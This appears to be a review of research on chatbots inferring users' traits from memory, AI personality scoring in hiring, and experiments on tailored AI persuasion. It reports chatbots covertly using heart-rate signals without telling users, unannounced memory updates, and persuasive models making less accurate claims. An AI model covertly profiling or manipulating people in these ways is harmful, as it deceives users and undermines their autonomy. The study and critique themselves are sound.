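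That argument assumes that users share a clear expectation, which is not obvious because chatbots are so new. They have no custom comparable to doctors' centuries-old duty of confidentiality, and some people choose ChatGPT because it remembers them. Companies also shape the expectations they are later judged by. If every chatbot uses conversations for advertising for ten years, users may come to see this as normal. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they consider acceptable.

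### Which inferences users accepted

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could conclude from their chat histories. Their tool extracts facts from a user's messages, then draws conclusions about identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Participants rated about twelve conclusions each. They picked half of these themselves, and the tool selected the others as especially sensitive.

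Most participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the 215 conclusions as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. One compared the tool to a journal because it revealed patterns that were hard to see in the chats. The accuracy ratings are weak evidence that the conclusions were correct, since participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues also accepted two noticeably different profiles of themselves. But the ratings show that people don't automatically reject being profiled.

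Still, 14 of the 18 participants felt uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Some conclusions were wrong. The tool took a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into ChatGPT and treated it as a fact about that person. It also treated a single request as a habit. When another participant brainstormed for an acting course for business students, the tool inferred that the participant was interested in acting.

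Other conclusions were correct but unwelcome: those about one participant's gender identity, another's unpublished research and a third's struggle to combine caregiving with her studies. The third said she hadn't realized how much she had told OpenAI. Participants saw no good reason for the system to have 23 of the 166 conclusions they considered accurate. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

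Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising. Average comfort was 3.2 for intrusive conclusions they expected and 1.7 for those that surprised them. The groups were small, with 12 and 23 conclusions, but the pattern fits what participants said. One woman was disturbed that the tool could work out from her earlier chats that she might be socially isolated.

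The table shows how comfortable participants were, on a scale from 1 to 5, with different uses of the conclusions.

| Who would use the conclusion, and for what | All conclusions | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

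Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return, but had no such agreement with the other recipients. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or worries about status. These answers roughly fit the theory of contextual integrity. But each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the study can't show whether people would accept ads that the AI company itself selects, as OpenAI does.

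Monteiro and colleagues' study probably underestimates how uncomfortable other people would be, because it had only 18 participants, most of them experienced AI users who were willing to have a tool analyze their histories. The conclusions also came from that tool, not from ChatGPT. They show what a model might conclude, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which conclusions ChatGPT draws or keeps.

### Correction, expiry and consent

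In addition to an off switch, participants asked for ways to correct wrong conclusions, keep correct ones away from other companies and let some expire. Several also objected to broad claims based on a single remark.

The most obvious remedy is a profile that users can see and correct, and OpenAI's memory summary partly provides this. Monteiro and colleagues recommend also showing the messages behind each conclusion, because participants used them to trace mistakes. Zaman and Hoque suggest a small notice with an undo button whenever a chatbot saves something about a user's health. In their tests, ChatGPT didn't always display a notice when it updated its memory.

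Correction works best for facts such as a job or a city, since people may not notice errors in a description of their personality. Correcting a profile also makes it more accurate, which helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Users should therefore be able to delete a conclusion about themselves as easily as they can correct it, without giving a reason.

A system could deal with the undated cough by deleting saved symptoms, moods and worries after a few weeks unless the user wants to keep them. Someone with a chronic illness would have to confirm it once, which is a small inconvenience. But if the original chats remain and ChatGPT can search them, it could infer the same thing again the next day. The time limit would therefore have to apply to the chats ChatGPT can search as well as to its saved memories.

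The strictest option is for a chatbot to save inferences about a user's personality or emotional state only if the user has opted in. Zaman and Hoque propose similar controls for health and finances that would still let ChatGPT remember a user's writing style. An opt-in would protect the many people who never open the settings.

It is hard to decide what counts as psychological. Dash and colleagues quote an entry about a user who wants to work on self-regulation, which is a goal but also hints at a trait. A filter that blocked every desire and intention would make memory much less useful, while a narrow one would miss many revealing entries. Requiring users to opt in before entries are saved also doesn't stop the system from drawing a conclusion during a conversation and using it for an ad.

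Rules about use avoid some of this. A company could promise not to use information about a person's emotions, personality or relationships for advertising, whether or not it had saved that information, and users would not have to answer any questions. Asking permission for each use would give users more control, but Monteiro and colleagues warn that too many requests could become an unreasonable burden. People would probably start to approve them without reading. European users also have legal rights to see and erase their data, but these help only those who know what to look for.

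### Rewriting questions before ChatGPT sees them

Users can also try to keep personal information out of their messages. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user and suggests a more neutral version. For example, it would replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting.

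The researchers adapted three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters in two ways, by fine-tuning each on about 87 examples or by putting ten examples in the prompt. A prediction took less than half a second. They also estimated that if ChatGPT saved something from every message, the share of memories with sensitive information would rise from 28% to between 32% and 35%, a small difference given how unreliable the labels are.

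The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new version revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for the fine-tuned model and in all cases for the prompted one. Two of the researchers reached similar figures and found that ChatGPT's answers remained just as useful in 87% to 91% of cases.

This result is promising, but the test was very small and measured only whether the new wording was less personal than the old. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from it. Someone who asks five general questions about quitting cannabis in a month probably has a personal reason for asking, and as in Zaman and Garimella's experiment, messages that each seem harmless can together reveal something personal. Users would also have to trust the tool with their original messages, so it would ideally run on their own computers, though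 models of this size need powerful ones.

Rewriting works best for requests that many people could have made. For example, a general question about quitting cannabis gets much the same answer as a personal one. But no neutral version of "Can you please love me?" would get the young adult who wrote it the answer they wanted, because they were not asking for information.

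## Job interviews scored for personality

Some employers use software to hold first interviews by text and estimate applicants' personalities from their answers. Applicants have less choice about this than ChatGPT users, who can delete a memory or switch personalization off, because declining the interview usually means giving up the chance at the job. Employers can reject applicants because of a wrong estimate, and the applicants may never learn what the estimate was.

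### From typed answers to trait scores

Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2022) describe one such system, InterviewBERT, in *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*. They worked for Sapia, a Melbourne company that sells interview software. Sapia still offers chat interviews, and its page *New Research Proves the Value of AI Hiring* names InterviewBERT as one of the models that evaluate them. In *World-first research reveals ChatGPT is an extrovert*, Sapia's head of marketing, Belfield, lists Starbucks, Qantas and Woolworths Group among its clients.

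Applicants answer five to seven questions, such as "Describe a time when you missed a deadline or personal commitment", in an average of 110 words each. InterviewBERT estimates the six traits of the HEXACO model from these answers: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. HEXACO resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. According to *AVI-Personality* (2026), HEXACO predicts misconduct and integrity at work better than the Big Five, which explains its appeal to employers.

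Dai and colleagues started with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on 3,030,018 answers from 505,013 applicants. Each is a single typed answer, though Matšenas and colleagues call them interview transcripts. This stage used no personality scores. The model learned how applicants write by predicting hidden words and whether one sentence followed another.

The scores came from about 58,000 applicants who had also rated themselves on statements about their personality. To spare them the full list of nearly 50 statements, the company asked most of them about only some of the traits, so between 8,317 and 23,293 people rated themselves on each trait. The researchers fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each trait. When a new applicant finishes the interview, the system turns each answer into an embedding, uses 100 decision trees to convert the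 embedding into a trait score, and averages the scores across all answers.

Among applicants whose data the researchers had set aside for testing, the correlation between the model's scores and self-ratings averaged 0.37, ranging from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.45 for openness. A much simpler method based on word frequencies and topics averaged 0.33, so training on three million answers added little. At a correlation of 0.37, if an employer picks the quarter of applicants who score highest on a trait, only about 41 in 100 of them will be in the top quarter by their own ratings.

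The self-ratings are also a doubtful reference, because people gave them while applying for a job. They averaged 4.3 for conscientiousness, apparently out of 5, while the Kent State participants, who were not applying for a job, averaged 2.7. The questionnaires and the groups differed, but applicants have a reason to call themselves hardworking. InterviewBERT may therefore have learned partly to recognize people who present themselves well to employers.

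### From a trait to job performance

Even a perfect personality score helps an employer only if the trait affects how well people do the job. Suppose that InterviewBERT's scores correlate with a trait at 0.37 and that the trait correlates with job performance at 0.2. If nothing else connects the scores with performance, the correlation between them is the product of the two:

0.37 × 0.2 = 0.074

The scores would then explain about 0.5% of the differences in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, 52% of the applicants the system scores in the upper half would also perform in the upper half. If the employer used the self-ratings themselves, the figure would be 56%.

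A large employer might still find this worthwhile. If it hired the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the average new employee would do better than about 55% of all applicants. But for any one applicant, the decision would be only slightly better than random.

The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and the real one depends on the trait and the job. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites psychologists who say personality tests' power to predict performance is "often disappointingly low". Others accept the Big Five for hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, warns against treating older estimates as fixed, since researchers have recently corrected many of them.

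Interview scores could predict performance better than the product suggests if they pick up something besides personality, such as writing skill or the effort an applicant puts into the answers. Combining several traits could also improve prediction. But a system that succeeds by measuring writing skill isn't measuring personality, and it would put good warehouse workers who write badly at a disadvantage.

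The direct test of whether these scores predict job performance is to score all applicants, hide the scores from recruiters, and later compare the scores with the performance of those hired. Dai and colleagues had no performance data. Sapia's page *Chat-based interviews reliably predict job fit* cites a study of more than 46,000 applicants, but that study compared applicants' answers with a HEXACO personality questionnaire, so it tested only whether personality traits can be inferred from text.

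*Predicting Job-Hopping Motive of Candidates Using Answers to Open-ended Interview Questions* (2020) used interview answers to estimate whether applicants were inclined to change jobs often. The estimates correlated with openness at 0.25, which the researchers took as a sign that open people are more likely to leave. But they had also inferred openness from the applicants' language, so the two scores could correlate because both depend on the same words, even if open people stay in their jobs as long as anyone else.

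### Scores that change with the file format

A personality score should not depend on whether an applicant sends a PDF or a text file. Rhea and colleagues tested whether it does in Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial systems that estimated personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles instead of interviews. They compared the scores each person received under different conditions, using data collected from 94 people, mostly in 2020 and 2021. They considered a correlation of 0.90 between scores the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

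| What changed | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | 0.08 to 0.69 | Not tested |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | As low as 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | 0.96 to 1.00 | Identical scores |
| LinkedIn profile scored again after 7 to 10 months | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

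Humantic AI's low figures resulted from the way it handled LinkedIn profiles. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, the system used the LinkedIn profile and ignored the résumé. It also permanently linked that profile to any email address in the document, in one case the address of someone the applicant had listed as a reference. The researchers could change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

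The researchers ran some of the Humantic AI comparisons four months apart, so changes to the software may explain part of the difference. Both products may have changed since the audit. The participants were young, and the audit did not examine whom employers hired. Crystal gave identical scores to the same text a month later but different scores to the same résumé as a PDF, which shows that a system can pass one test of reliability and fail another.

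General-purpose language models do no better with résumés. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, asked three models to label 72 students high or low on each Big Five trait. The models were right 44% to 63% of the time, about as often as guessing, and agreed with one another no more than chance. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B labeled all 72 students high in conscientiousness and low in neuroticism. The models were small, and the prompt told them not to refuse, but a stronger model would still have to work from résumés, where people rarely mention their anxieties.

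Employers could use audits like these before buying a system. They can submit the same answers twice, change the format or replace a few words with synonyms, and see whether the same applicants still pass. Equal pass rates for different groups prove little, just as equal recall proved little in depression screening. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a warning that audits limited to such rates could end up "rubber-stamping" flawed tools.

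*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) examines another option, in which a system declines to score an applicant when the evidence is too thin or small changes reverse the decision. Its public test set consists of synthetic interviews with reference labels that AI helped produce, so its results still need confirmation with real applicants. None of these audits tested Sapia's interviews, and the evidence for InterviewBERT's accuracy comes from the company that sells it.

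### Applicants whom the scores may penalize

People who write in a second language may give shorter answers, and InterviewBERT's scores depend slightly on length. Applicants who wrote more received higher scores for extraversion (r = 0.15) and conscientiousness (r = 0.12). Length was more weakly correlated with applicants' own ratings of both traits (r = 0.08). Someone who writes less because of a language barrier could therefore seem a little less outgoing and diligent, but Dai and colleagues don't report results by first language. Rhea and colleagues found that Humantic AI's extraversion scores were slightly less stable for non-native English speakers, but their study included only 33 of them. This evidence doesn't establish that second-language writers are at a disadvantage, but it is a reason to test for one.

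Women may lose out if an employer selects for openness. Dai and colleagues report that men's inferred openness scores were 0.31 standard deviations higher than women's. If an employer kept the top quarter of applicants on this trait, about 30% of men and 20% of women would pass. Under a common American rule of thumb, a pass rate below four fifths of another group's is a warning sign of discrimination, and here women's rate would be two thirds of men's. However, the paper's test statistics imply a gap of only about 0.17. At that gap, 28% of men and 22% of women would pass, which would just meet the rule. Men also rated themselves higher on openness, so the model did not create the difference.

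The strongest concerns for autistic applicants involve questionnaires. The Daily Dot reported that one applicant who took a personality test from Aon, a large provider of hiring assessments, remembered statements such as "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". Many autistic people have this difficulty, so an honest answer could lower the score of someone who would do the job well. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Law360 that vendors "tend to completely ignore" how their products affect disabled people.

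Text interviews might suit some autistic applicants better than in-person ones, since nobody judges their eye contact or small talk. But questions about helping a team or handling conflict invite answers about social life, and a system trained on other people's answers might score a preference for working alone as low agreeableness. To test this, researchers would need to compare the scores of autistic and non-autistic applicants whose job performance is similar.

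Applicants may benefit from using AI to draft their answers. According to Belfield, when Sapia analyzed answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, both models scored higher than people on extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The personality scores of an applicant who submits such an answer therefore partly reflect the chatbot. Dai and colleagues write that Sapia flags plagiarized answers, but newly generated text isn't copied from anyone.

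In the study by Koizumi and colleagues, a language model rewrote each résumé for a particular job. This usually raised the candidate's rating for the job, and one model changed its extraversion label for 39% of the students. Such rewriting most clearly penalizes people who write their own answers and compete with polished ones. If an employer forbids AI help and tries to detect it, applicants who write formally risk being falsely accused of using it.

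Applicants also behave differently when they expect a machine to judge them. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes experiments in which people presented themselves as more analytical than they had in an honest self-description days earlier. In a simulation based on the results, more than a quarter of those who met a strict cutoff for logical thinking under machine assessment would have missed it with a human assessor. This helps applicants who correctly guess what the machine scores highly, a skill that has little to do with the job.

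### Whether software is fairer than an interviewer

Employers have a serious argument for these systems. Human interviewers form impressions from an applicant's face, voice, race or age, often without noticing, and their mood can affect the result. Dai and colleagues argue that software can avoid much of this by asking everyone comparable questions in writing and scoring the answers the same way. It can also interview every applicant for a popular job, even when recruiters would have time to meet only a few.

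Much of this advantage comes from the interview's structure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that standard questions, standard scoring and a clear connection to the job strengthen an interview. An employer can have all three without estimating personality, for example by having recruiters read anonymous answers and rate how well each applicant solved a work problem. Personality scores weaken the connection to the job, since someone can handle an angry customer well without being agreeable.

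Dai and colleagues did not compare InterviewBERT with human interviewers, so their study can't show which is more accurate or less biased. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a video interview experiment in which applicants exaggerated for an AI evaluator, which rated them as highly as applicants who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators did better in this respect, generally penalizing the exaggeration. Applicants exaggerated less when told in detail how the AI would evaluate them, so employers have an inexpensive way to limit the problem.

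InterviewBERT can also highlight the words in an answer that had the most weight, which Dai and colleagues present as a way to open the "black box". A rejected applicant might learn from this that "enjoy" and "team" affected their extraversion score, but not how extraversion relates to the job.

Scoring every applicant the same way can also spread a mistake. If many employers buy the same system, an applicant whose writing style it scores wrongly may be rejected by all of them, whereas someone rejected by a prejudiced interviewer at one company can try elsewhere. Employers that use such scores at all should treat them as one piece of evidence and let rejected applicants ask for a person to read their answers.

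### Complaints and lawsuits

Most disputes so far concern questionnaires, video interviews or résumé screening, not personality estimates from text. In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against Aon. The ACLU argued that Aon marketed its tests deceptively and that one of them, the ADEPT-15 personality test, disadvantaged autistic and other neurodivergent people. According to Legal Dive, Aon replied that its assessments followed legal and professional guidelines and that its clients used them alongside other checks.

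In December 2025, Dustin Jones, an autistic and biracial applicant, sued Aon and the outsourcing company MarketStar in a federal court in Illinois (*Class Action Complaint*, 2025). The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had dismissed his earlier complaint, which left him free to sue. Jones alleges that MarketStar required Aon's tests for all its jobs in the United States and often rejected low scorers before anyone read their applications. He also alleges that Aon never studied whether the tests disadvantage autistic people. He has yet to prove these claims.

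In March 2025, the ACLU (2025) filed complaints on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman. The software company Intuit had refused her a promotion after an automated video interview by HireVue. She had asked for captions written by a person, according to her account for the ACLU of Florida, and later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her claim that the system could not transcribe her speech accurately. A typed interview would have avoided this barrier.

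In the newest complaint, from October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a test by Criteria Corporation in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism, so employers could screen out autistic people without asking about a diagnosis.

The case that has advanced furthest is against Workday, whose software screens job applications for other companies. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026, Claims Journal reported that Workday would have to face claims over its screening tools in a California lawsuit (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).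 The case was still open in August, when Bramwell wrote that it could have far-reaching consequences (*AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, 2026). It matters for personality scoring because Mobley sued the software company rather than an employer that rejected him. If Workday loses, vendors of interview software may also be held responsible for the applicants their clients reject.

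## Experiments on persuasion tailored to a person's profile

Advertisers, political campaigns and chatbot companies could use personality scores to tailor what they say to each person, and many warnings about profiling assume that this would make them much more persuasive. Researchers have tested this assumption on groups ranging from 24 volunteers to three million Facebook users. Their results disagree, partly because they don't all define a profile the same way.

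### What a message can be tailored to

Suppose a chatbot is meant to get someone to exercise more. It could use demographic facts, such as the person's age, and recommend a class for people over 60. It could use an opinion the person has stated, for example that gyms are boring, and suggest a walk in the woods instead. Or it could use a psychological trait and describe exercise to an extravert as a way to meet people.

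Only the last approach depends on psychological profiling. Most companies already know their customers' age and gender, and people often state their opinions without being asked. If a chatbot persuades people better because it knows their age, we learn little from that about the danger of letting it infer their neuroticism.

To find out what a profile adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with an untailored one by the same writer. Some instead compare the tailored message with one aimed at the opposite kind of person, which makes tailoring look better if mismatched messages put people off. Others compare an AI that has a profile with a person who doesn't, so they can't tell whether the AI or the profile made the difference.

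### Facebook ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence, from three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality traits, but it did let them target users by their likes. The researchers used a database of people's likes and personality questionnaire scores to profile each user from a single like, treating people who liked "Stargate" as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

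In the largest campaign, a British beauty retailer advertised to 3,129,993 women, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw an ad matching their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw an ad for the opposite type (238 purchases among 1.58 million women, compared with 152 among 1.55 million). Matching made no difference to the number of clicks.

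The second campaign advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people, using ads tailored to high or low openness. People who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one, but almost all of this difference came from people with low openness. People with high openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad (0.54% compared with 0.48%), though this could be due to chance.

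Only the third campaign compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one. It promoted a puzzle game to 534,250 people who liked similar games and who were, on average, introverted. An ad that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day got 15% more installs than the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action". The new ad may have been more appealing to people in general, not just introverts, although the researchers present additional evidence against this.

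In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argue that the design makes it difficult to infer cause and effect, because other factors may be related to both the targeting and the purchases. One such factor is probably Facebook's software, which decides who within an audience sees an ad. In the crossword campaign, one ad reached 8,926 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 18,210. The two groups may have differed in more than the ad they saw.

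### Messages that ChatGPT wrote for a trait

People had to write the ads in 2017, but in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT wrote them from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet". The study's seven parts had 1,788 participants in total, who completed a 30-statement personality questionnaire.

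In the early parts, participants compared two iPhone ads written for opposite ends of a trait. Extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and open people tended to prefer the ad written for high openness, but agreeableness made no difference. In the largest part, with 471 people, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion preferred the extraverted ad more strongly, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality had no clear effect. Over the whole study, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

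The last part compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people based on each person's most unusual trait, which the researchers knew from questionnaires completed months earlier. People with low conscientiousness, for example, got an ad for a weekend in Rome that told them not to care about schedules. Participants who first saw a tailored ad for Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic ad. For Nike sneakers, the difference was $5 and could be due to chance.

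Nobody paid for anything. In another part of the research, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad. Matching the ad to their extraversion improved their opinion of it but had no clear effect on how much they said they would pay.

These results come from accurate questionnaire scores. A profile inferred from chats would be less accurate, so the effect would be smaller. The same multiplication as for interview scores and job performance gives about 0.13 (0.29 × 0.44) for Peters and colleagues' chatbot that secretly assessed users. For their plain assistant, it gives about 0.03 (0.29 × 0.12), which is close to zero. On the other hand, today's models can write much better ads than GPT-3 could.

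Political ads seem to work similarly. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, four groups of 440 to 804 people in the UK each rated ten political ads and found those that matched their openness more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes follow-up experiments in which warnings did not eliminate this advantage. A rule that only requires advertisers to label tailored ads may therefore not protect people much.

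### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

The most widely reported experiment used demographic data, not personality traits. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the GPT-4 opponents and half of the human opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the statement being debated from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

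The table shows how much higher or lower the odds were that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent, compared with a debate against a person who had no data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the six facts | -15.7% | -42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | -16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

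The 81.2% increase means odds of 1.812 to 1, not that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people. When GPT-4 and a person were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). Its average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

The 81.2% also combines two advantages, because it compares an AI that had data with a person who didn't. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that this difference was significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data (interval -2.9% to +127.6%). The data may well have helped a lot, but the experiment was too small to establish that it helped at all.

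*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and people were about equally persuasive. Pooling studies doesn't yet show whether personalization makes messages more persuasive, because only one of the seven, the debate experiment, tested it.

### How little a profile adds to a persuasive chatbot

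A much larger experiment did isolate the effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the changes with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

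They tried three methods of personalization:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant had given for it, to the chatbot's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details about each person.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

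None of the three methods added more than one point. The table compares their average gain with the gains from other changes.

| What changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training the model | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, for open models | 2.32 |
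| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a written message from it | 3.60 |

The estimate for personalization is precise, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the others. The instruction to use facts worked best with the most persuasive models, but it also made their claims less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

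Knowing a person may still help a model persuade them, for two reasons. First, the researchers gave the models only stated opinions and demographics, so the result doesn't cover psychological traits. Second, a chatbot without a profile still learns about people during the conversation. If someone says that they oppose a tax because their parents run a farm, any competent model will respond to that. The reward model also chooses replies based on everything said so far, so it adapts to the user even without personal data. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to what the model learns from the conversation.

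Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that tailoring political messages to demographics didn't make them more persuasive in their earlier experiment. A profile might be expected to matter more for a written message, which can't adapt as a conversation can. Hackenburg and Margetts warn against reading too much into the result because they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

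*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also tested written texts, with 835 Americans and ten political issues. Texts that GPT-4 had personalized using participants' profiles changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (a difference of -0.01 standard deviations). A small open model changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more after additional training on persuasive arguments than before it. All the AI texts were personalized, so the experiment can't show what the profiles contributed, but it does show that a profile isn't enough to make a model persuasive.

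Advertising research gives a similar impression. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people chose between AI and human ads that matched their openness or neuroticism. They preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, nearly a tie. In a second experiment, 800 people saw ads with appeals that work on most people, such as an expert's approval or a product's popularity, and chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones, so they don't show whether tailoring works. The tie means that a company can get ads as good as those of human experts at almost no cost, and can therefore afford a different one for every type of customer.

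### What a wrong profile costs

A profile can also be wrong, and most experiments avoid this problem by using what people have said about themselves. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, deliberately included wrong profiles. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or give some of it to six cancer charities. Each charity had a post written by GPT-4.5 or a person. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, political views and religiosity, and some matched a person with the opposite characteristics. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might get a post meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

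In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, but mismatched posts raised less. In the second, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus, more than the 11.1% for generic posts, while mismatched posts received about the same as generic ones, at 11.0%. The gain from matching was tiny, about a quarter of a cent out of a ten-cent bonus.

The ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, and its matched posts as no more persuasive than the generic ones. Readers did not rate mismatched posts written by people lower than generic ones, perhaps because the writers tailored them less obviously.

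Whether mismatched messages put people off matters to anyone who wants to use inferred traits, because such profiles are often wrong. If a mismatched message works as well as a generic one, a persuader can tailor every message. If it puts people off, an inaccurate profile may be worse than none, and the persuader should send generic messages to everyone whose profile is uncertain. The mismatches in this study were extreme, though. A system that misjudges someone usually gets some characteristics right, so its mistakes would probably do less to put people off.

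### A chatbot that reads the heart rate

A persuader may gain more from knowing how a person feels at the moment than from a profile of what the person is usually like. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 people wearing a virtual reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after every reply, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the measurements.

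Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot that received the signals 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the one that didn't 2.33. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

These effects are far larger than those of the profiles in the other experiments, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot without signals was also not told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. With that instruction, the model asked fewer questions and made more statements, which alone may have made it more convincing. The researchers did not check whether the model judged people's emotions correctly. A better test would be to give the model someone else's heart rate and see whether the advantage remains.

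After two conversations, the researchers told participants about the measurements. The difference in persuasiveness ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot with signals changed fewer minds than before. People might therefore become more critical of a manipulative chatbot without becoming harder to influence. This is uncertain because the sample was small and the disclosure always came midway through the session, when participants may have been getting tired.

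### Why a small effect can matter across millions of people

In the beauty campaign, about 15 of every 100,000 women bought something after a matched ad, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. More than 99.98% of the women in each group bought nothing, so knowing whether an ad was tailored barely helps predict what any one woman would do. But if the difference was real, matching would produce about 530 additional sales in a campaign that reached ten million women. The retailer also paid about £8 per sale with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ones.

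The same applies to opinions. Suppose ten million people's opinions on a policy follow a bell curve around 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30. If every opinion shifts by 0.43 points, the average gain from personalization in the British experiments, about 57,000 people move from opposing the policy to supporting it. That could decide a very close vote, even though none of them would notice such a small shift and no survey of a thousand people would detect it.

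The total effect of untailored persuasion also grows with the size of the audience. The average conversation in the British experiments shifted opinions by 9.4 points, which would move about 1.2 million of the same ten million people. Profiling would account for less than a twentieth of this, so anyone who can get millions of people to discuss politics with a chatbot has little need to profile them.

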